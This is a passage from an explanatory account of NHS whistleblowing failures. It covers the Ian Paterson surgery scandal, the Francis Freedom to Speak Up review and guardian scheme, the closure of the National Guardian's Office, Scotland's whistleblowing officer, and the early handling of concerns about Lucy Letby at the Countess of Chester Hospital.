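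Paterson's private patients often suffered the opposite harm, surgery they had not needed. He treated them at two hospitals, Parkway and Little Aston, which belonged to Bupa until 2007 and then to Spire Healthcare. More than a fifth of the Spire patients who gave evidence to the Paterson Inquiry described unnecessary surgery, and some learned years later that they had never had the cancer he had told them about. This did not show up in Spire's routine figures, which covered infections, complications and returns to the operating theatre. A surgeon who operates on healthy people can do well on all of these. Verita, a consultancy that reviewed the case for Spire, recorded an allegation that only Paterson and his breast care nurse could see the pathology reports. Paterson told the inquiry that pathologists had taken part in weekly meetings about his patients.

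Between 1998 and 2011, Paterson treated 4,424 people for breast symptoms at the trust and performed mastectomies on 1,207 of them. Spire's hospitals counted 6,617 of his patients from 1997, of whom 4,077 had surgery. Patient Safety Learning's *Government response to the independent inquiry report into the issues raised* (2021) estimates that he could have harmed more than 1,000 people. The exact number of mastectomies he left incomplete is unknown because the records do not distinguish them from ordinary ones.

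### Eight years of warnings

| Date | Who raised concerns | What the trust's managers did |
|---|---|---|
| 2002–03 | Two pathologists | Told them that managers already knew and not to worry |
| Late 2003 | Two oncologists, one of whom had audited 100 patients | Commissioned an internal report, then tried to improve team meetings |
| April 2004 | A visiting quality assurance team | The chief executive asked for reassurance and received it |
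| Spring 2007 | A new breast surgeon and two oncologists | Opened an investigation under disciplinary rules |
| December 2007 | Six colleagues, in a letter to the chief executive | Got Paterson to agree to stop two procedures, but let him go on operating |
| 2008 | An outside surgeon who watched five operations | Let him go on operating |
| 2009 | The regional cancer statistics unit | Continued to collect data and to describe his overall results as acceptable |
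| 2010–11 | An oncologist, to a new chief executive | Suspended Paterson and recalled his mastectomy patients |

Managers had most of the information they needed by the end of 2003. Andrew Stockdale, one of the oncologists, had gone through 100 consecutive patients referred to him that year. Paterson had done about 90 per cent of their surgery, which included 41 mastectomies and 55 lumpectomies in all. Stockdale told Kennedy that a breast surgeon looking at these data would have noticed within about half an hour that some women had had more than one "mastectomy", and would have asked what was going on.

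He and his fellow oncologist, Dr Fernando, took their concerns to Mark Wake, the trust's lead clinician for cancer. In his note of the meeting, Wake recorded Fernando as saying, "Difficult to tell if they've even had an operation." But Wake did not ask for the audit data. His report, in January 2004, began by praising Paterson's "industry" and the team's performance against waiting-time targets. It described bad relations within the team and a high rate of "positive margins", meaning cancer at the edge of the removed tissue. It also said that colleagues thought Paterson's surgery might put appearance before completeness. The medical director for surgery thought this referred to lumpectomies. Kennedy concluded that it covered the mastectomies too, though he could not confirm this because Wake declined to meet him.

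Wake called for a new audit of the margins, which nobody carried out. According to one pathologist, the pathologists and the clinicians each thought the other group was doing it. The medical director arranged four away days for the team, and Paterson's manners improved for a while. The oncologists did not see Wake's report until 2012, when the trust rediscovered it. By then, the managers who had heard of it remembered it as a report about teamwork.

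Fernando concluded that he would get nowhere without proof that women were being harmed, and that the only proof would be cancers coming back. On the figures Kennedy heard, 100 women with tissue left behind would have three or four recurrences a year between them if the cases were spread evenly over the decade. At that rate, it could take years to convince a sceptic.

Kennedy thought that managers should never have waited for this. The women had agreed to a mastectomy and received something else, which was wrong whether or not their cancer came back, and managers didn't need statistics to establish that. Fernando and Stockdale had raised the consent problem in 2003, and an outside expert raised it in 2007, but senior managers did not formally take it up until mid-2011.

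### A disciplinary case

In 2007 the trust appointed another breast surgeon, Mr Ingle, who saw some of Paterson's patients when covering for him. Ingle soon raised concerns, and the oncologists repeated theirs. In response, the chief executive, Mark Goldman, and the medical director, Ian Cunliffe, opened a human resources case under the national disciplinary rules for doctors. Rex Polson, a physician at the trust, looked into Paterson's behaviour towards colleagues, and Colm Hennessy, a breast surgeon from outside the trust, examined his surgery.

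The trust responded more seriously than it had in 2004, but it treated a warning about patients as a case about an employee. It took advice from the National Clinical Assessment Service, which helped employers deal with doctors whose performance was in question. The service tried to work out how Paterson could rejoin the team and reach an acceptable standard, and the trust drew up an action plan for him. A non-executive director was supposed to oversee the investigation. Everyone in the process therefore had a task concerning Paterson. Cunliffe, as medical director, also had a duty to the patients, but no one had the separate job of deciding whether Paterson should keep operating on women during the investigation. The managers at Chester later got into a similar position when they took up a grievance from the nurse whom consultants suspected.

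The disciplinary process was also confidential. A breast care nurse who was preparing women for surgery asked Cunliffe whether there was anything she should know, and he told her these were "HR issues". The women knew nothing about the investigation when they agreed to let Paterson operate. Martin Lee, the outside surgeon who came to watch him in 2008, did not know there had been earlier reports. He still thought some of the surgery was rushed, and was unsure whether it was complete.

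The board was badly informed too. Kennedy found that it received one formal briefing between 2007 and 2010, and that the non-executive director never reported back to it. Goldman and Cunliffe later told the Paterson Inquiry that they had updated the board regularly. The trust that had by then absorbed Heart of England searched for supporting documents and found only a draft report from June 2009.

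### The limits on his surgery

At the end of December 2007 Paterson agreed to stop performing cleavage-sparing mastectomies and shaves after mastectomy. The trust let him continue with other breast surgery, including ordinary mastectomies, and relied largely on him to keep the agreement. Kennedy later told the inquiry that he thought Paterson had performed 42 more cleavage-sparing mastectomies after that. In April 2011 Paterson breached the agreement by operating again on one woman to remove tissue he had left behind. Three months later another specialist found that she still had about 400 grams of it on one side.

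Some colleagues thought that the trust should have suspended Paterson. One of them pressed Goldman on this and recalled him saying that the trust's lawyers had advised that Paterson might sue if he was suspended without evidence of actual harm. Goldman was particularly worried that private hospitals would also suspend Paterson, and that Paterson would claim for his lost earnings. If this account is right, Paterson's large private practice made it riskier for the trust to protect its own patients. Goldman told the inquiry that he had followed legal advice and the guidance of the time.

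The trust wrote to Spire about the restrictions in January 2008. Paterson agreed to observe the same limits there, and Spire left the investigation to the trust. In July 2009 the trust told Spire that his patients' rates of cancer recurrence were normal. Two local GPs said that a Spire manager had told them in 2008 that Paterson brought in too much money to be suspended. The manager denied it, and the inquiry could not establish who was right. The inquiry recommended a single public record of each consultant's work across the NHS and private hospitals. The government accepted this in principle, according to UK Parliament.

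Managers also tried to identify the former patients at highest risk, and in 2009 they invited 12 of them to return. Three outside experts had advised that the records could not show whose operations were incomplete. The managers consulted Paterson himself about which women to include, though he denied that his method was dangerous. Women who were not on the list kept turning up at clinics in need of examination. In 2010 the General Medical Council considered complaints about Paterson but imposed no conditions on his registration, because it relied on the trust's assurances about his results.

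Mark Newbold replaced Goldman as chief executive in August 2010. Within about six months, one of the oncologists approached him in the hospital car park and offered to send him the old audit. Newbold also met women who had heard about the concerns but had never had a follow-up appointment. The trust suspended Paterson in May 2011 and soon began recalling all his mastectomy patients. Spire stopped his breast surgery that month and the rest of his surgery in June. According to Kennedy, the trust suspended Paterson because he had broken the 2007 agreement and failed to obtain consent, not because of the recurrence rates that had been argued over for years.

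In April 2017 a jury convicted Paterson of 17 counts of wounding with intent and three of unlawful wounding. The judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison, which the Court of Appeal increased to 20 in August. The charges concerned nine women and one man, all private patients, so the verdicts do not cover the NHS operations his colleagues had reported. The inquiry left the coroner to decide whether patients had died because of his treatment.

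### What happened to the colleagues

Many of those who raised concerns told the Paterson Inquiry that they had faced bullying or aggression. One witness said Goldman had shown Paterson the December 2007 letter. The witness then took Paterson into a scanning department that was closed at the time, where Paterson berated them. The trust moved one person who had raised a concern to a different part of the organisation. The pathologists, who also did private work, lost Paterson's business after they signed the letter.

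The General Medical Council later investigated four of the doctors who had complained to Goldman in 2007. The inquiry understood that this was because they had worked alongside Paterson, and not a direct result of their speaking up. But the doctors noticed that colleagues who had kept quiet seemed to be left alone. One recalled, "my world caved in". Even if the regulator had good reason to ask what each of them had known, the investigations are unlikely to have encouraged others to sign a letter of complaint.

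Kennedy sympathized with the oncologists but thought they should have gone further. They worked for another trust and could have asked its managers for help, and when all else failed they could have gone to the General Medical Council. Instead they sometimes sent women back for more surgery, or treated them as though they had not had a mastectomy, which was in effect true. This was probably the best they could do for each patient, but it did nothing to stop Paterson from operating on others.

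About a dozen other professionals told the inquiry they had known at the time that colleagues had complained, and some took this as a reason not to complain themselves. The two pathologists also kept quiet for several years after managers brushed them off in 2003. Managers' inaction therefore left the original problem in place and reduced the number of people willing to report it again.

### Why disciplinary cases are confidential

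There are good reasons to protect a doctor under investigation. An accusation may be mistaken or come from a rival, and patients who hear of it will probably go elsewhere before the outcome is known. Paterson told a patient that the allegations were a vendetta, a claim that an innocent surgeon could reasonably have made. The 2005 rules were also meant to curb the long exclusions of earlier years. The same protections matter to whistleblowers who face disciplinary charges.

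Under the rules, managers had to consider restricting or excluding a doctor at the outset, so the trust was not forced to let Paterson keep operating. Much of the blame therefore belongs to the people who applied the rules. But the rules also gave Paterson protections that he could enforce, and perhaps sue over, while the patients did not know about the case and had nobody to argue for them in it.

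The inquiry recommended that hospitals suspend a healthcare professional whenever an investigation reveals "any perceived risk to patient safety". This rule would have stopped Paterson years earlier, but its threshold is very low. Almost any complaint about a doctor's work implies some risk to patients, so a hostile colleague or manager could use the rule to remove someone quickly. Kennedy suggested a more workable test, in which hospitals would consider how bad the consequences would be if the concern were true and, if they were serious enough, pause the work while somebody examined the evidence. The trust could have stopped Paterson's breast surgery on that basis in 2003, and kept the investigation confidential, without first deciding whether he had done anything wrong.

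## The Freedom to Speak Up review and the guardian scheme

While the trust in Solihull was recalling Paterson's patients, the barrister Sir Robert Francis was chairing a public inquiry into serious neglect of patients at Stafford Hospital, run by Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust. His February 2013 report called for a more open NHS, and ministers accepted nearly all of it, but staff who raised concerns continued to report reprisals. In June 2014 the Health Secretary, Jeremy Hunt, announced a second review, led by Francis, about whistleblowers.

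Francis published *Freedom to Speak Up* in February 2015. The full text is an appendix to HCPC (2015), a paper by the Health and Care Professions Council, which regulates paramedics and physiotherapists among others.

### What staff told Francis

More than 600 people and 43 organisations wrote to the review. Francis and his team met over 300 people, and independent researchers received more than 19,500 replies to their staff surveys. Francis did not judge individual cases, and some of the people who wrote to him had wanted a full public inquiry that would do so.

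Most of the letters described bad experiences but, like the calls to Protect, they cannot show how common such treatment was. The surveys are a somewhat better guide. Among trust staff who had raised a concern, over 30 per cent felt unsafe afterwards. Of those who had never raised one, 18 per cent said they did not trust the system and 15 per cent feared victimisation. Francis also accepted that trusts dealt with thousands of reports satisfactorily.

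The accounts he heard were very similar. A member of staff raised a concern, and managers responded with counter-allegations or disciplinary charges and made little effort to investigate. Contributors mentioned bullying most often. Some had lost their jobs, and a few spoke of suicide attempts. Student nurses with good records said that assessors had suddenly criticised or failed them. Finding work elsewhere was difficult because the NHS is almost the only employer in many clinical fields, and leaving one trust on bad terms could make another reluctant to hire them.

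Employers told Francis that some staff raised concerns to avoid action over their own poor performance. He agreed that this happened. But a person with a bad motive can still be right about a danger to patients, and he thought trusts had used doubts about motive as an excuse not to check. He also criticised trusts' lawyers, who tended to prepare a defence against a tribunal claim instead of helping to settle the original problem.

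Staff who kept quiet said they did so mainly because they feared for their careers or, like the pathologists at Solihull, believed that nothing would happen if they spoke up.

### The 20 principles

Francis set out 20 principles under five themes, with 38 actions to put them into practice.

| Theme | Principles |
|---|---|
| Culture (1–6) | Staff feel safe to speak; raising concerns is routine; no bullying; leaders are visible; employers value those who speak up; staff have time to reflect on their work |
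| Handling of cases (7–9) | Informal and formal routes; prompt, fair and blame-free investigations; early use of mediation |
| Support for good practice (10–17) | Training; a choice of people to approach; help with finding another NHS job; transparency; accountability; an independent national officer; coordination between regulators; recognition for organisations that do well |
| Vulnerable groups (18–19) | The same principles for students and trainees, and for staff in general practice and other primary care |
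| The law (20) | Stronger legal protection |

Several of the recommended actions addressed trusts' failure to act on concerns. A trust should establish the facts of a concern before considering any related disciplinary action. Investigators should be independent of the matter and have time set aside to investigate. The chief executive or another board member should regularly review every formal concern, and the person who raised it should nearly always get some feedback. Francis also wanted the director in charge of safety, rather than the human resources department, to run the policy on speaking up.

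Other actions dealt with retaliation. Trusts should suspend people only to protect patients or staff, or where they suspect a crime or tampering with evidence. If colleagues can no longer work together, the person who spoke up should ideally not be the one who moves. Chief executives should personally check that any confidentiality clause in a settlement with a departing employee is in the public interest. A barrister's summary, *Sir Robert Francis' Review of Whistleblowing Processes in the NHS* (Glynn, 2015), also highlights Francis's warning that employers may refer whistleblowers to professional regulators as a reprisal.

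Francis proposed two new roles. Each NHS organisation would have a Freedom to Speak Up guardian, modelled on posts that a few trusts had already created. An Independent National Officer would support the guardians and review cases that trusts had handled badly.

### What Francis declined to recommend

Francis proposed the national officer instead of a stronger independent body with power to review staff concerns, which he thought would take responsibility away from trusts and add delay and bureaucracy. He still saw a gap in oversight, because nobody outside a trust normally examined how it had investigated a concern or treated the person who raised it. A new body would have needed legislation and money, so he suggested that the existing regulators set up the officer jointly. The officer would advise trusts and ask them to look at a case again, but would not investigate the concern itself.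 When the report appeared, the trade magazine HSJ pointed out that the post would have no binding powers and would depend on other regulators to act.

Francis also chose not to make guardians compulsory, since he thought boards should decide what suited their organisation. But according to Glynn, Hunt accepted all the recommended actions on the government's behalf and said that every organisation should immediately appoint a guardian with a direct line to the chief executive. The NHS Standard Contract, which sets the terms on which the NHS buys care, later required organisations to have a guardian.

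He would not insist on outside investigators or fixed timescales, because concerns vary so much. That is a fair reason not to set a single deadline for finishing every case. But the 2005 rulebook already set time limits for investigating doctors, and a deadline for starting work or sending a first reply would have suited almost any concern.

The Bristol inquiry had favoured a mild form of regulation for managers, but Francis advised waiting to see whether the government's new "fit and proper person" test for directors worked. He rejected cash rewards for whistleblowers as unnecessary and undesirable.

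He thought the 1998 Act gave inadequate protection, but he was unwilling to propose general changes because it covers every employer in the country and he could not foresee the effects outside the NHS. He did ask the government to protect people whom NHS employers refuse to hire because they have blown the whistle. His priority was to improve how concerns were handled so that fewer people would need a tribunal.

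These choices left trusts in control of almost every stage, including trusts that had ignored or punished their staff. Francis was relying on leadership to improve, and on the guardian to notice where it hadn't.

### How a guardian handles a concern

Suppose a theatre nurse thinks one surgeon's patients are having repeat operations too often. She has told her ward manager, who was not interested, so she finds the guardian's details on the trust's website.

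The guardian's first task is to listen, thank her and find out what she has seen. They also discuss who may know her name. She can let the guardian use it, or speak in confidence, which means the guardian does not tell others who she is. She could also have sent an anonymous note. Francis thought trusts should treat anonymous concerns as formal ones, though they are harder to investigate because nobody can ask the writer questions. Even if she speaks in confidence, the surgeon may guess who complained if only four nurses work in that theatre.

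The guardian then takes the concern to someone who can act on it, in this case probably the medical director. Francis wanted guardians to be able to approach anyone in the organisation, including the chief executive, and to go outside it if necessary. If the medical director is part of the problem, the guardian can go to the executive or non-executive director responsible for speaking up, or to the chair of the board.

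From this point the medical director is in charge, as with any other concern about a doctor. The guardian asks what has happened, presses for a timely answer and checks that nobody is punishing the nurse. *Witness Statement of Charlie Cassell* (Cassell, 2025), given in evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry, adds that the non-executive lead can help make sure the investigation is rigorous. Cassell was director of operations and strategy at the National Guardian's Office, which trained and led the guardians.

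When the trust reaches a decision, the guardian makes sure the nurse hears about it. She may not learn everything, because the surgeon has a right to some privacy, but she should at least find out whether anyone looked into her concern. The guardian also asks her whether she would speak up again.

Finally, the guardian records the case without her name, under headings such as patient safety or bullying, and the board reviews the combined figures for all cases. A sudden rise in patient safety cases may prompt a good non-executive to ask questions, but directors cannot tell from a total whether this surgeon is dangerous.

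### What a guardian cannot do

A guardian does not investigate the concern. In the nurse's case, the guardian would not read the surgeon's notes or judge whether the repeat operations were necessary. A guardian also cannot suspend anyone, overrule a manager or order the trust to investigate. If the medical director listens but does nothing, the guardian can only take the concern to somebody more senior or to an outside body.

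A guardian would have been more useful at Bristol than at Solihull. At Bristol in the summer of 1994, a guardian could have taken the anaesthetists' letter past Roylance to the trust's new chair, who later pressed for an outside review. At Solihull, the managers had already heard the oncologists' warnings by the end of 2003, so a guardian could have done little more than keep asking about them.

The trust also usually employs the guardian. Francis wanted the chief executive to appoint someone who would act "in a genuinely independent capacity", which is difficult for a person whose job may depend on that chief executive. Cassell conceded that conflicts of interest, real or perceived, can be hard to manage. Some trusts hire a guardian from an outside company, which may look more independent, but Cassell warned that an outsider is less visible to staff and knows less about the trust. In his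 office's survey for 2022/23, 92 per cent of respondents supporting NHS trusts said they had got the job through fair and open competition. This indicates that recruitment was mostly proper, but not what happens when a guardian has to challenge the chief executive.

Many guardians also have too few protected hours for the role, which some do as volunteers or as part of another job. Protect, the whistleblowing charity, reports in *What’s next for whistleblowing in the NHS* that guardians have to handle serious safety concerns alongside workplace grievances, without being able to prioritise the former. Some of its callers had found their guardian very helpful, but many others said they had received no meaningful support. Protect also found confusion about the role. A nurse may expect the guardian to hold the trust to account, while the guardian sees the role as supporting her through the trust's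 own process.

### The National Guardian's Office

The National Guardian's Office opened in April 2016 to put Francis's proposal for a national officer into practice. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (2025), the office had 16 staff and funding of about £1.5 million a year. The CQC hosted the office, employed its staff and appointed the National Guardian. NHS England provided about four-fifths of the funding.

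The office mainly supported guardians. It trained them, kept a public register of them, ran their networks, collected quarterly figures on their cases and gave them confidential advice. NHS England's *Future of Freedom to Speak Up*, a consultation paper from early 2026, put the office's workload at about 4,000 enquiries a year, mostly about routine matters such as training and data returns.

The network grew beyond hospitals. The National Guardian's Office *Annual Report April 2025* (2026) counted more than 1,500 guardians in NHS organisations, private healthcare companies, hospices and national bodies. They took on over 38,000 cases in 2024/25.

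The office also carried out case reviews, later called speak up reviews, when it had information that speaking up was not working as it should. A review could cover one organisation or a wider group of staff. Two of the last reviews looked at workers trained overseas and at temporary workers, many of whom feared losing future shifts if they complained. Each review ended with non-binding recommendations.

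The office had no statutory powers of its own. Cassell told the Thirlwall Inquiry that it did not audit guardians and could not investigate a concern or make a trust improve its arrangements. If it discovered that an organisation had no guardian, it wrote to the chief executive or the chair, pointed to the Standard Contract and offered help. He said this usually worked, but when it did not, the office had to ask NHS England or the CQC to step in. He described its methods as "soft influence", which others could dismiss. The office had repeatedly asked for more, and wanted to become a separate body with legal powers like those of its counterpart in Scotland.

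### Scotland's whistleblowing officer

The Scottish version grew out of the same review. In June 2015 the Scottish Government's *Independent National Whistleblowing Officer* announced a national officer, citing Francis's recommendations as the reason. But Scotland put the role into law, and since April 2021 it has belonged to the Scottish Public Services Ombudsman, who already investigated the public's complaints about the health service and could require organisations to hand over information.

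*Witness Statement of Rosemary Agnew*, given to the Thirlwall Inquiry in January 2025 when Agnew held the post, describes the Scottish officer's powers. The officer writes the standards for handling concerns, and every NHS provider in Scotland must comply with them. She can examine how a health board investigated a concern, whether anyone suffered for raising it, and the substance of the concern, including clinical judgements. In the theatre nurse's case, the officer could therefore ask whether the medical director was right to conclude that the surgeon was safe.

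A whistleblower normally has to complete the local process first. In 2022–23 the second, fuller stage of that process took an average of 75 working days, or about three and a half months. The officer then obtains the board's file, interviews witnesses and takes specialist advice where necessary, according to INWO's *What to expect when we receive a complaint about your organisation*. Both sides can comment on a draft before the officer publishes an anonymised report and lays it before the Scottish Parliament. The officer asks for evidence that the board has carried out any recommendations. The officer cannot investigate matters that an employment tribunal has decided or is deciding.

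Four months or more is too long if patients may be in immediate danger. The officer can intervene sooner by referring a concern to the board for someone who is afraid to raise it, and then asking for updates. Agnew had done this about 19 times. If she believed a person threatened the health or safety of others, she could pass the information straight to the police or a regulator.

By January 2025 her office had closed 30 detailed investigations. It upheld the complaint fully or partly in 20 and rejected it in three, and the two sides agreed on a solution in five. The officer can only make recommendations, but Agnew said that no board had ever refused to carry one out. The obligation to hand over information and the prospect of a critical report to Parliament seem to have been enough to make boards comply.

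Thirty cases are too few to show that patients in Scotland are safer, and Agnew said that nobody had yet really tested the legislation. She was cautious about copying the model in England, where the health service is much bigger and organised differently. Her office was receiving about 120 cases a year. England has roughly ten times as many people, so the same rate would produce about 1,200 cases, too many for 16 staff. That supports a larger budget, and Cassell accepted that new powers would require one.

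### The Dash review and the end of the office

English ministers took the opposite approach. The Health Secretary had asked Penny Dash to review six patient safety bodies, and she reported in July 2025. She argued that the NHS had responded to each scandal by creating new organisations, until around 40 had some formal role in the quality of care, and that staff could not keep up with all their recommendations.

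Dash's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* concluded that the National Guardian's Office duplicated trusts' work, that guardians were now in place, and that an office inside the CQC was distant from the people it was supposed to influence. She expected staff concerns to have a higher profile and get a faster response if responsibility for speaking up sat firmly with trusts. She recommended that trusts keep their guardians, that the government abolish the post of National Guardian, and that the CQC check every organisation's arrangements.

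The argument about duplication is only partly convincing. NHS England was already responsible for the national policy on speaking up, so the two bodies did overlap. But a trust cannot credibly review its own failure to listen, and no single trust would train guardians for the whole country or compare their figures.

The government accepted the recommendation, and the office closed on 30 June 2026. NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* sets out who took over its work the next day.

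| Work of the office | Arrangements since 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training | NHS England hosts the basic course online; employers must make sure that new guardians complete it |
| Advice and networks for guardians | NHS England |
| Figures on cases | NHS England collects them from trusts and regional planning boards; it has paused collection from general practice and private providers for 2026/27 |
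| Public register of guardians | Closed; each organisation publishes its own guardian's details |
| Speak up reviews | Ended; NHS England will share lessons from its data, casework and contact with guardians |
| Checking local arrangements | The CQC, when it inspects how well a trust is led |

Trusts also have to arrange independent psychological support for their guardians once a national scheme ends on 31 December 2026. The National Guardian's Office confirmed in August 2025 that the guardian role would stay in the Standard Contract for 2026/27.

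### The dispute over independence

People who objected to the closure worried mainly about where guardians would now turn for advice. A guardian who believes that the chief executive is burying a concern would have to consult a confidential adviser who works for NHS England, which oversees trust boards. Guardians and others said in the consultation that this might deter guardians from asking for help. In April 2026 HSJ (2026) reported experts' warnings that the takeover would have a "chilling effect" on staff. The government also planned to merge NHS England into the Department of Health and Social Care, which would bring the advisers closer to ministers, who have an interest in good news about the NHS.

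In *Supplementary written evidence submitted by Dr Penny Dash, Chair, NHS England*, Dash sent her review to MPs who were examining the government's Health Bill. She had recommended closing an independent-minded office, and she now chaired the organisation that had absorbed much of its work. A guardian who already distrusts NHS England is unlikely to find her argument reassuring, though her position is no reason to think it wrong.

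The best reply is that the office was never very independent. Its staff worked for one regulator, most of its money came from NHS England, and it had to go to those two bodies whenever a trust ignored it. Cassell himself said people would have doubted the office's independence whichever health body housed it. Some respondents to the consultation welcomed the authority NHS England would bring, since a trust can more easily ignore an office without powers than the body that oversees its board. NHS England also promised to keep the staff who advise guardians "suitably separate" from those who handle whistleblowers' disclosures.

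That promise keeps a guardian's conversation separate from one part of NHS England, but the fear is about the whole organisation. But the office the critics were defending could not have stopped a determined chief executive from suppressing a concern. The clearest loss is the speak up reviews, which let a body with no responsibility for trusts' performance criticise them publicly. Many respondents to the consultation said that even these had achieved less than intended.

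Protect instead wanted guardians to concentrate on helping individual whistleblowers and leave the trust's culture to its board, with one non-executive responsible for every route by which staff raise concerns. It also called for the CQC to work more like the Scottish officer, with legal standards for how trusts handle concerns, and investigations when a trust breaches them. Under the arrangements that began in July, the CQC assesses whether a trust has an effective guardian scheme, but a nurse whose trust has not acted on a concern still has no equivalent of the Scottish officer to take it to.

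## The Countess of Chester Hospital, 2015 to 2018

The first deaths that worried doctors at the Countess of Chester Hospital came in June 2015, four months after Francis published his review and before the national guardian scheme began. The hospital, in north-west England, had a neonatal unit for babies born early or sick, where two or three babies died in an ordinary year. Eight died in 2015 and five in the first half of 2016.

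Stephen Brearey was the consultant in charge of the unit, and Ravi Jayaram was the clinical lead for children's services. The senior managers were Tony Chambers, the chief executive, who had trained as a nurse; Ian Harvey, the medical director; Alison Kelly, the nursing director, who was also the executive responsible for safeguarding; and Sue Hodkinson, the director of human resources.

Juries in 2023 and 2024 convicted Lucy Letby, a nurse on the unit, of murdering seven babies and attempting to murder seven others. Letby says she is innocent, and many medical specialists dispute the evidence against her. The convictions stand, but the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which investigates possible miscarriages of justice, is considering them. Thirlwall did not re-examine them. According to Patient Safety Learning, her inquiry had to look at the families' experiences, whether people should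 have raised suspicions and called the police earlier, and how well the hospital's governance worked.

### The deaths and the rota

Three babies died within two weeks in June 2015. Brearey and the ward manager, Eirian Powell, checked who had been on duty and found that Letby had been there each time. Brearey later remembered saying that it couldn't be "nice Lucy". The coincidence was weak evidence at that stage, because Letby worked full time, took extra shifts and was qualified to look after the sickest babies, which made her more likely than most nurses to be present when a baby died.

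Babies continued to die that autumn, and Letby's name kept coming up. In February 2016 Brearey and his colleagues reviewed the deaths with a neonatologist from Liverpool. They found no medical cause common to the deaths, but several babies had deteriorated suddenly and without explanation. Brearey sent the review to Harvey and Kelly and asked to discuss it. They met him in May, after Powell had moved Letby from night shifts to day shifts.

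The consultants thought they had made their fear obvious that spring by pointing out that one nurse had been present at the deaths. The managers said that nobody told them plainly until the end of June that anyone suspected deliberate harm. Both accounts could be honest, because Brearey's written review did not accuse anyone, and doctors who are afraid of being wrong about a colleague tend to hint. Bolsin had the same difficulty in Bristol when he put his warning about deaths into a letter about something else.

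Two brothers from a set of triplets, called Baby O and Baby P by the courts and the inquiry, died on 23 and 24 June 2016. On the evening of the second death, Brearey telephoned Karen Rees, the senior nurse on call for the executives, and asked her to keep Letby off work. By his account, he asked whether she would take responsibility if anything happened to another baby, and she said yes. Rees disputed his version and said he had given her no evidence. Letby worked the next day, and another baby collapsed. The jury could not agree whether Letby had harmed that baby.

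IBTimes UK's *Lucy Letby Inquiry* (2026) reports that Thirlwall found managers missed several chances to act on concerns about Letby, including warnings before Baby O and Baby P died. It says three babies might have survived. The Department of Health and Social Care says more firmly that earlier action would have saved some of the babies.

### The move to an office job

In the last days of June the consultants discussed by email whether to call the police. Harvey replied that action was under way and told them to stop emailing about it. Executives and consultants then met several times. One witness's notes of a meeting on 6 July, shown to the Thirlwall Inquiry (2024), included the phrase "test the hypotheses it is one nurse". The witness recalled that one person's involvement was one of several possible explanations, and that there was a view that the trust needed to investigate further.

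This was a reasonable way to approach an unexplained rise in deaths, which can have many causes. But it meant the managers set out to learn whether the suspicion was true, when safeguarding rules required them to act before they knew.

The managers did take the most important protective step, which was removing Letby from the unit. She was on two weeks' leave at the time of the meeting. After discussion of letting her return under supervision, the trust moved her in July to an office job in its risk and patient safety department. That same month it stopped admitting the most premature babies to the unit. Deaths fell afterwards, but the trust had changed both the staff and the patients, so the fall alone doesn't show which change was responsible.

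The trust's records did not mention the reason for any of this, which was that consultants suspected someone of harming babies. Counsel told the Thirlwall Inquiry (2024) that the executives' risk register for July 2016 listed a temporary change to admissions, an outside review and "an apparent increased mortality". The suspicion was missing from that register, the urgent risk register and the minutes of the directors' group, so a non-executive director who relied on these documents would not have learned of it.

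### Speak Out Safely

The trust already had a scheme for staff concerns, called Speak Out Safely. It was internal, so concerns raised through it stayed with the trust's own managers. The consultants first went up the ordinary hierarchy instead, from the ward manager to the medical and nursing directors, as most doctors would.

The consultants' concerns eventually appeared in the scheme's log under June 2016, the BBC (2024) reported from the hearings. Counsel asked Kelly whether this had been an attempt to "rewrite the past" once the police were involved. The police did not become involved until 2017, so counsel was implying that somebody may have made the entry long after its date. Whenever it was made, the entry led to nothing beyond what the consultants had already asked for.

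Kelly was also the executive to whom staff were supposed to report safeguarding concerns. A doctor with a safeguarding role at the hospital told the inquiry that she had been afraid to approach Kelly. Kelly said this upset her, that she had a "very open door policy", and that nobody else had ever told her they were afraid to raise a concern. The last point is weak evidence, because people who fear a manager are unlikely to tell her so.

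A Freedom to Speak Up guardian would probably have taken the consultants' concern to Harvey or Kelly, who had already heard it. The guardian could then have gone to the chair, Sir Duncan Nichol, but he and the board knew about the concern by mid-July. The consultants had reached everyone in the trust with the power to call the police.

### The Royal College review

The executives asked the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health for an invited review, and the reviewers came at the beginning of September 2016. Their terms of reference covered how the service was run, including its staffing and leadership. The trust did not ask them to establish why each baby had died or to investigate Letby. An invited review would have been a poor way to do either, because its members have no power to obtain evidence and no training in detecting crime.

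The consultants told the reviewers about their suspicion, and the reviewers also interviewed Letby. They found staff shortages and other weaknesses but no clear explanation for the deaths, and recommended a thorough external review of each unexpected one. Harvey then asked Jane Hawdon, a neonatologist in London, to read the case notes. She advised that several deaths needed further forensic investigation, but the trust did not arrange it.

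By January 2017 the executives were presenting these reviews to the board as evidence that the unit's problems came from its leadership and from slow responses to sick babies. The reviews did include such criticisms, but they had not investigated Letby and so had not cleared her, and both had recommended more work on the deaths.

According to the Health Secretary's summary of her report, Thirlwall concluded that the RCPCH should have known "as soon as they were engaged" that this was a matter for the police. The college had already apologised in its *Written Closing Submissions* (2025) for not supporting the paediatricians enough. For months, the review let the executives say that experts were looking into the deaths, although those experts were not examining the question the consultants had raised.

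### The grievance and the apology

In September 2016 Letby lodged a grievance, a formal complaint by an employee about her treatment at work. The trust had removed her from the job she was trained for, and she said managers had not been open with her about why. A manager from another department investigated, and a panel upheld the main part of her complaint that winter.

The panel had to decide whether the trust and Letby's colleagues had treated her fairly, and it had no means of finding out whether she had harmed anyone. After it ruled in her favour, managers acted as if it had settled both questions. Patient Safety Learning records that by early 2017 she was exploring a return to clinical work, and that Chambers had asked the paediatricians to attend mediation with her.

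On 26 January 2017, Chambers and other executives met the consultants. According to the consultants, Chambers told them he had spent hours with Letby and her father and that the matter was closed. He wanted them to apologise to her, and said there would be consequences if they crossed the line he was drawing. The consultants sent Letby a letter of apology about a month later. Jayaram attended mediation with her, but Brearey did not.

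Mediation was a strange response to a suspicion of murder, though it is a sensible way to deal with a dispute between colleagues, and Francis had recommended using it early. If the consultants were wrong, Letby needed her name cleared, which an apology from them could not do, and if they were right, the trust was asking doctors to make peace with a person who had killed their patients.

The consultants also faced threats of referral to the GMC. Letby's parents wanted the trust to report Brearey and Jayaram, and the consultants learned of this while the executives were pressing them to apologise. Susan Gilby, who succeeded Harvey as medical director in 2018, has said he advised her to pursue the paediatricians through the GMC. Gilby told the Thirlwall Inquiry (2025) that she replaced Chambers as chief executive that September and that the trust unlawfully excluded her in December 2022. That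 dispute led to her tribunal claim.

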